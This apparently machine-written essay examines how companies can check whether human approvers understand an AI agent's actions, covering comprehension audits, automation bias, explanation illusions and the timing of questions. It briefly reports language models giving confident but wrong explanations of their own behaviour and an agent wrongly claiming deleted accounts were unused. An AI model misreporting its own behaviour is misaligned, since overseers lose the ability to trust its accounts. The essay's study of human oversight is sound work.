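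Working out what to change in an input to get a different output seems harder than predicting the output. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Rawshan, Wang and Lim taught 340 people how a program classified wines or mushrooms, using decision rules, numerical weights or a mixture. With the rules on screen, people predicted 74.8% of the wine classifications correctly. But when asked to change a wine's classification by altering one property, people who had learned the rules succeeded 26.8% of the time, and those who had learned the weights 43.6%. Part of the gap exists because a guess between two classifications is right half the time, whereas a guess at which property to alter, and by how much, is usually wrong.

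People also did worse when Rawshan and colleagues hid the rules. For mushrooms, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9%. A manager may likewise be able to apply the 24-month filter while reading it but not from memory, which is another reason to leave it visible.

A company can't grade an approver's answers to counterfactual questions against the agent's own explanation, because that explanation may be wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour helped other models predict what they would do with altered inputs. The original models' explanations didn't help. After extra training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about altered cases were often wrong. The predictors were AI systems, so people might react differently. If the deletion agent says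 it would have spared any customer still using the service, the company still needs to run the agent or its filter on such a customer to check.

### Why people's own explanations are weak evidence

An examiner could ask the manager to explain the deletion instead of asking about invented customers. The explanation may reveal a mistake, but the manager's confidence in it is a poor indicator of its quality.

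In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. People learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked and rated their understanding again. Their second ratings were lower.

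People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. This matters for approvals because a manager can know every step of a monthly clean-up without knowing why the filter catches paying customers. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI system, so this false sense of knowing could grow as answers become easier to get.

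Practitioners' reports of how well they understand their agents fit this pattern. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour and 0.9% reported no understanding. In the interviews, where people had to describe what they understood, almost half described partial understanding or none. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this comparison isn't a test of the illusion.

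Examiners should score what the manager says about the deletion rather than ask the manager to rate their own understanding again after explaining. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding unrelated ones. A manager who had just failed to explain a zipper might therefore lower their rating for the deletion, even if they understood the deletion well.

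In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), researchers asked people to explain aloud what an agent had done to a spreadsheet and why. They counted the parts of each explanation that described a step or result, explained why a change happened, mentioned a formula or piece of logic, identified a mistake by the agent, or named a specific column, cell or value. An examiner could classify answers about the deletion the same way. "It removes old accounts" describes a result, while "it catches customers who connect through their own programs, because those connections don't count as logins" gives a cause and identifies a mistake. A simple count favours people who talk more, so an examiner should also check whether each statement is true.

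People can also give sincere reasons for decisions they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. For some pairs, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes by mentioning features that only that face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

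The experiment is a good reason for caution after a 9-second approval, although choosing between faces is a quick decision with nothing at stake, and a manager who had spent an hour on the deletion would probably notice if someone swapped it for another. If an examiner shows the manager the log after a quick approval and asks "Why did you approve this?", the manager may give a plausible reason whether or not they had one at the time. If the display had been false, as it was for Bybit's executives, the manager might defend an action they never saw. The examiner should first ask what the manager remembers approving, write down the answer, and only then show the record.

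### Comprehension audits

A live examiner can ask follow-up questions about an answer that sounds right. Bodkin and colleagues build their proposed comprehension audits around such questions. The audits are for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, where agents now write most of the code and people may approve research they can't explain. Nobody has piloted the audits yet.

Auditors first learn how the company's systems work. They then follow its projects and choose pieces of work to examine. They choose some at random, as in the earlier sampling calculation, and others because they are important or show signs of poor attention, such as falling numbers of review comments. The auditors prepare without telling the people responsible. Once they decide to go ahead, they hold the meeting before the team has time to learn what it missed.

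The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to say if an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. Auditors compare the answers with records from the time of the work, and can ask follow-up questions that aren't on their agenda. They make allowances for anxiety, disability and working in a second language.

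The team needs to understand the design, the software's behaviour and its own process thoroughly, and to know the findings and the analysis of results well. It doesn't have to explain what happens inside a language model beyond what experts in the field generally know.

| Result | When the auditors give it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone on the team can adequately answer each question about the important parts | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations |
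| Conditional pass | The gaps are in a less critical part, or appeared because someone left | The team has to fix them by a deadline |
| Failure | The team lacks an important concept, or has many gaps in an important part | The company pauses releases that depend on the work until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem |
| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | The company applies the same pause until it does |

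After repeated failures, the group responsible loses its permission to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, which should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a new meeting would give the team more time to study. Any pause stays in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline.

A fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues shows the value of a follow-up question. A team's software tests many versions of a model, scores each one and automatically promotes the best. The leader describes the design well. An auditor then asks how the software scores a test that stops early, and the leader replies that it excludes the test. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the software gives unfinished tests the median score of the completed ones, so it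 could promote a version that never finished its test. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

In a second fictional case, an engineer argues poorly for ignoring an odd test result, but can describe the result, its possible causes and the decision to leave it unresolved. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, so understanding is assessed separately from good judgement.

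The proposed pilot would have two auditors carry out at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time. Each audit would take roughly 45 hours, so a company could never do this for every deletion. It could instead have a colleague who knows the data question a manager for ten minutes about a few large deletions. The pilot would also check whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, which matters because an oral examination depends heavily on the examiner. But Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed problems.

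### Whether expecting questions makes people check more

Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to give staff a reason to understand their work beforehand, since they might have to explain it. They base this on *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), in which Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students and airline pilots do simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors from relying on it.

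That result doesn't show that a company can produce the same effect by announcing audits. The study compared people who felt accountable with people who didn't, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. In a fuller 1998 report on the pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that assigning accountability made no significant difference, although pilots who felt more accountable checked more.

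A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) gives better support. When the researchers held students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, the students missed fewer problems that the automated aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. The experiment took place in a laboratory, though, and can't show whether the effect would last through months of routine approvals.

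Telling managers that they may have to explain any large deletion is therefore worth trying, especially as it takes little effort. The company should ask managers to justify the accuracy of their decisions rather than the number of requests they clear. It can measure the effect by comparing how many planted requests managers catch before and after the announcement, or by introducing the rule for one randomly chosen group first.

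### Licences and minimum levels of understanding

Other professions examine people before giving them responsibility. In the US, a pilot's practical test includes oral questions as well as flying, and the aviation regulator publishes standards that list the knowledge, risks and skills for each task. Reactor operators take a written examination and an operating test, in which they must show that they understand the plant's controls and can respond when something goes wrong. They must also pass regular tests to keep their licences.

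People can earn a licence by studying the night before, as long as they know the material. A comprehension audit has to rule out last-minute study because its purpose is to establish what people knew when they approved a particular piece of work. A manager licensed to approve deletions might still have approved this one without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that existing licences cover engineered systems whose principles are well understood, unlike the most advanced AI models. The deletion filter is much closer to a reactor's controls in this respect, since someone can state exactly what it does.

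Before a company could license its approvers, it would need to decide how much they have to understand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which a person can still approve actions but can no longer oversee them. They divide it into three abilities and argue that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. For the deletion, the manager would need to be able to do the following:

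- Verification: question the agent's claim that nobody uses the accounts, and find evidence against it.
- Reconstruction: work out, without the agent's summary, how an account ends up on the list.
- Boundary awareness: recognise when the evidence is too thin to go ahead, and refuse or ask someone else.

Lin and colleagues want companies to test these abilities periodically, without AI assistance, because an approver needs them most when the AI system is wrong or unavailable. They also suggest including short counterfactual questions in everyday work. They argue that if an approver can't meet the threshold, the company should redesign the task, limit their role or give the responsibility to someone who can, rather than keep the approver merely to have someone to blame.

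The paper gives no number for the threshold and reports no test of it. It also argues, without measuring it, that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than weaken gradually. A company would have to set its own pass mark, perhaps by finding the score below which managers start to miss planted requests. Even then, a manager who passed would have shown only that they could have understood the deletion.

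### When to ask

To find out whether the manager did understand it, timing matters as much as the choice of question.

| When the company asks | What a good answer can show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The manager understands while they can still refuse | The question may have supplied the missing idea |
| After the decision, but before the deletion runs | The manager probably understood when deciding | The manager may defend a choice they have already made |
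| Immediately after the deletion | Much the same | The results may give away the answer, and it is too late to help customers |
| Weeks later | The manager understands now | The manager may have forgotten, or learned from complaints and colleagues |

Delaying the question can make a correct answer much weaker evidence that the manager understood. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that the manager understood. If the company asks immediately after the decision, 90% of managers who understood and 10% of the others would correctly say that the filter can catch paying customers. A correct answer would then raise the probability that the manager understood to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10), or 90%. Six weeks and many complaints later, 90% of those who understood would still answer correctly, but so would 80% of the others, who have since learned the answer. A correct answer would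 then raise the probability only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53%. A wrong answer would lower it to about 33%, since some managers who understood would have forgotten.

Short notice reduces this problem in a comprehension audit but doesn't remove it, because the work may have been finished months earlier. Records from the time can help. If the manager says they knew about customers' own programs when they approved the deletion, a message about those programs from the day before would support that claim. Without such a record, the examiner can ask how and when the manager found out, but has only the manager's answer to rely on.

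For large deletions, the best time to ask is after the manager presses Approve and before the software deletes anything. The system would store the first decision, ask two or three questions, and then let the manager confirm or withdraw the approval. The questions can't have influenced the first decision, and a manager who spots the problem while answering can still protect the customers. After a few deletions, managers will expect the questions and may prepare for them before they approve. Their answers will then be a slightly worse measure of how managers decide without questions, but more managers will check before approving.

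### Predictions recorded in advance

A manager can also write down what they expect the deletion to do, then compare that with what happens. Scientists do something similar in preregistration. Before collecting data, they record what they expect to find and how they will test it. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that preregistration is well suited to exposing scientists' illusions of understanding. Once an expectation is on record, nobody can quietly change it to fit the result.

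A prediction tests understanding only if people who understand the action would answer differently from people who don't. "The database will have 1,200 fewer accounts" is useless because anyone can copy it from the prompt. "The number of nightly connections to our service will stay the same" is much better. A manager who thinks nobody uses the accounts would agree with it, while one who knows about the customers' own programs would expect the number to fall.

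If the log is tamper-evident, an outside checkpoint taken before the deletion can prove that the manager didn't write the prediction afterwards. One correct prediction could be luck, so the company would learn more from a manager's record over many deletions.

If the company tests the prediction by deleting the accounts, it discovers the mistake only after harming its customers. It could instead block access to the accounts for a day, starting with a small random batch. A batch of 100 accounts would include at least one of the 40 paying customers about 97% of the time. If the connections stop, the company can unblock the accounts within minutes and ask the manager to explain what went wrong.
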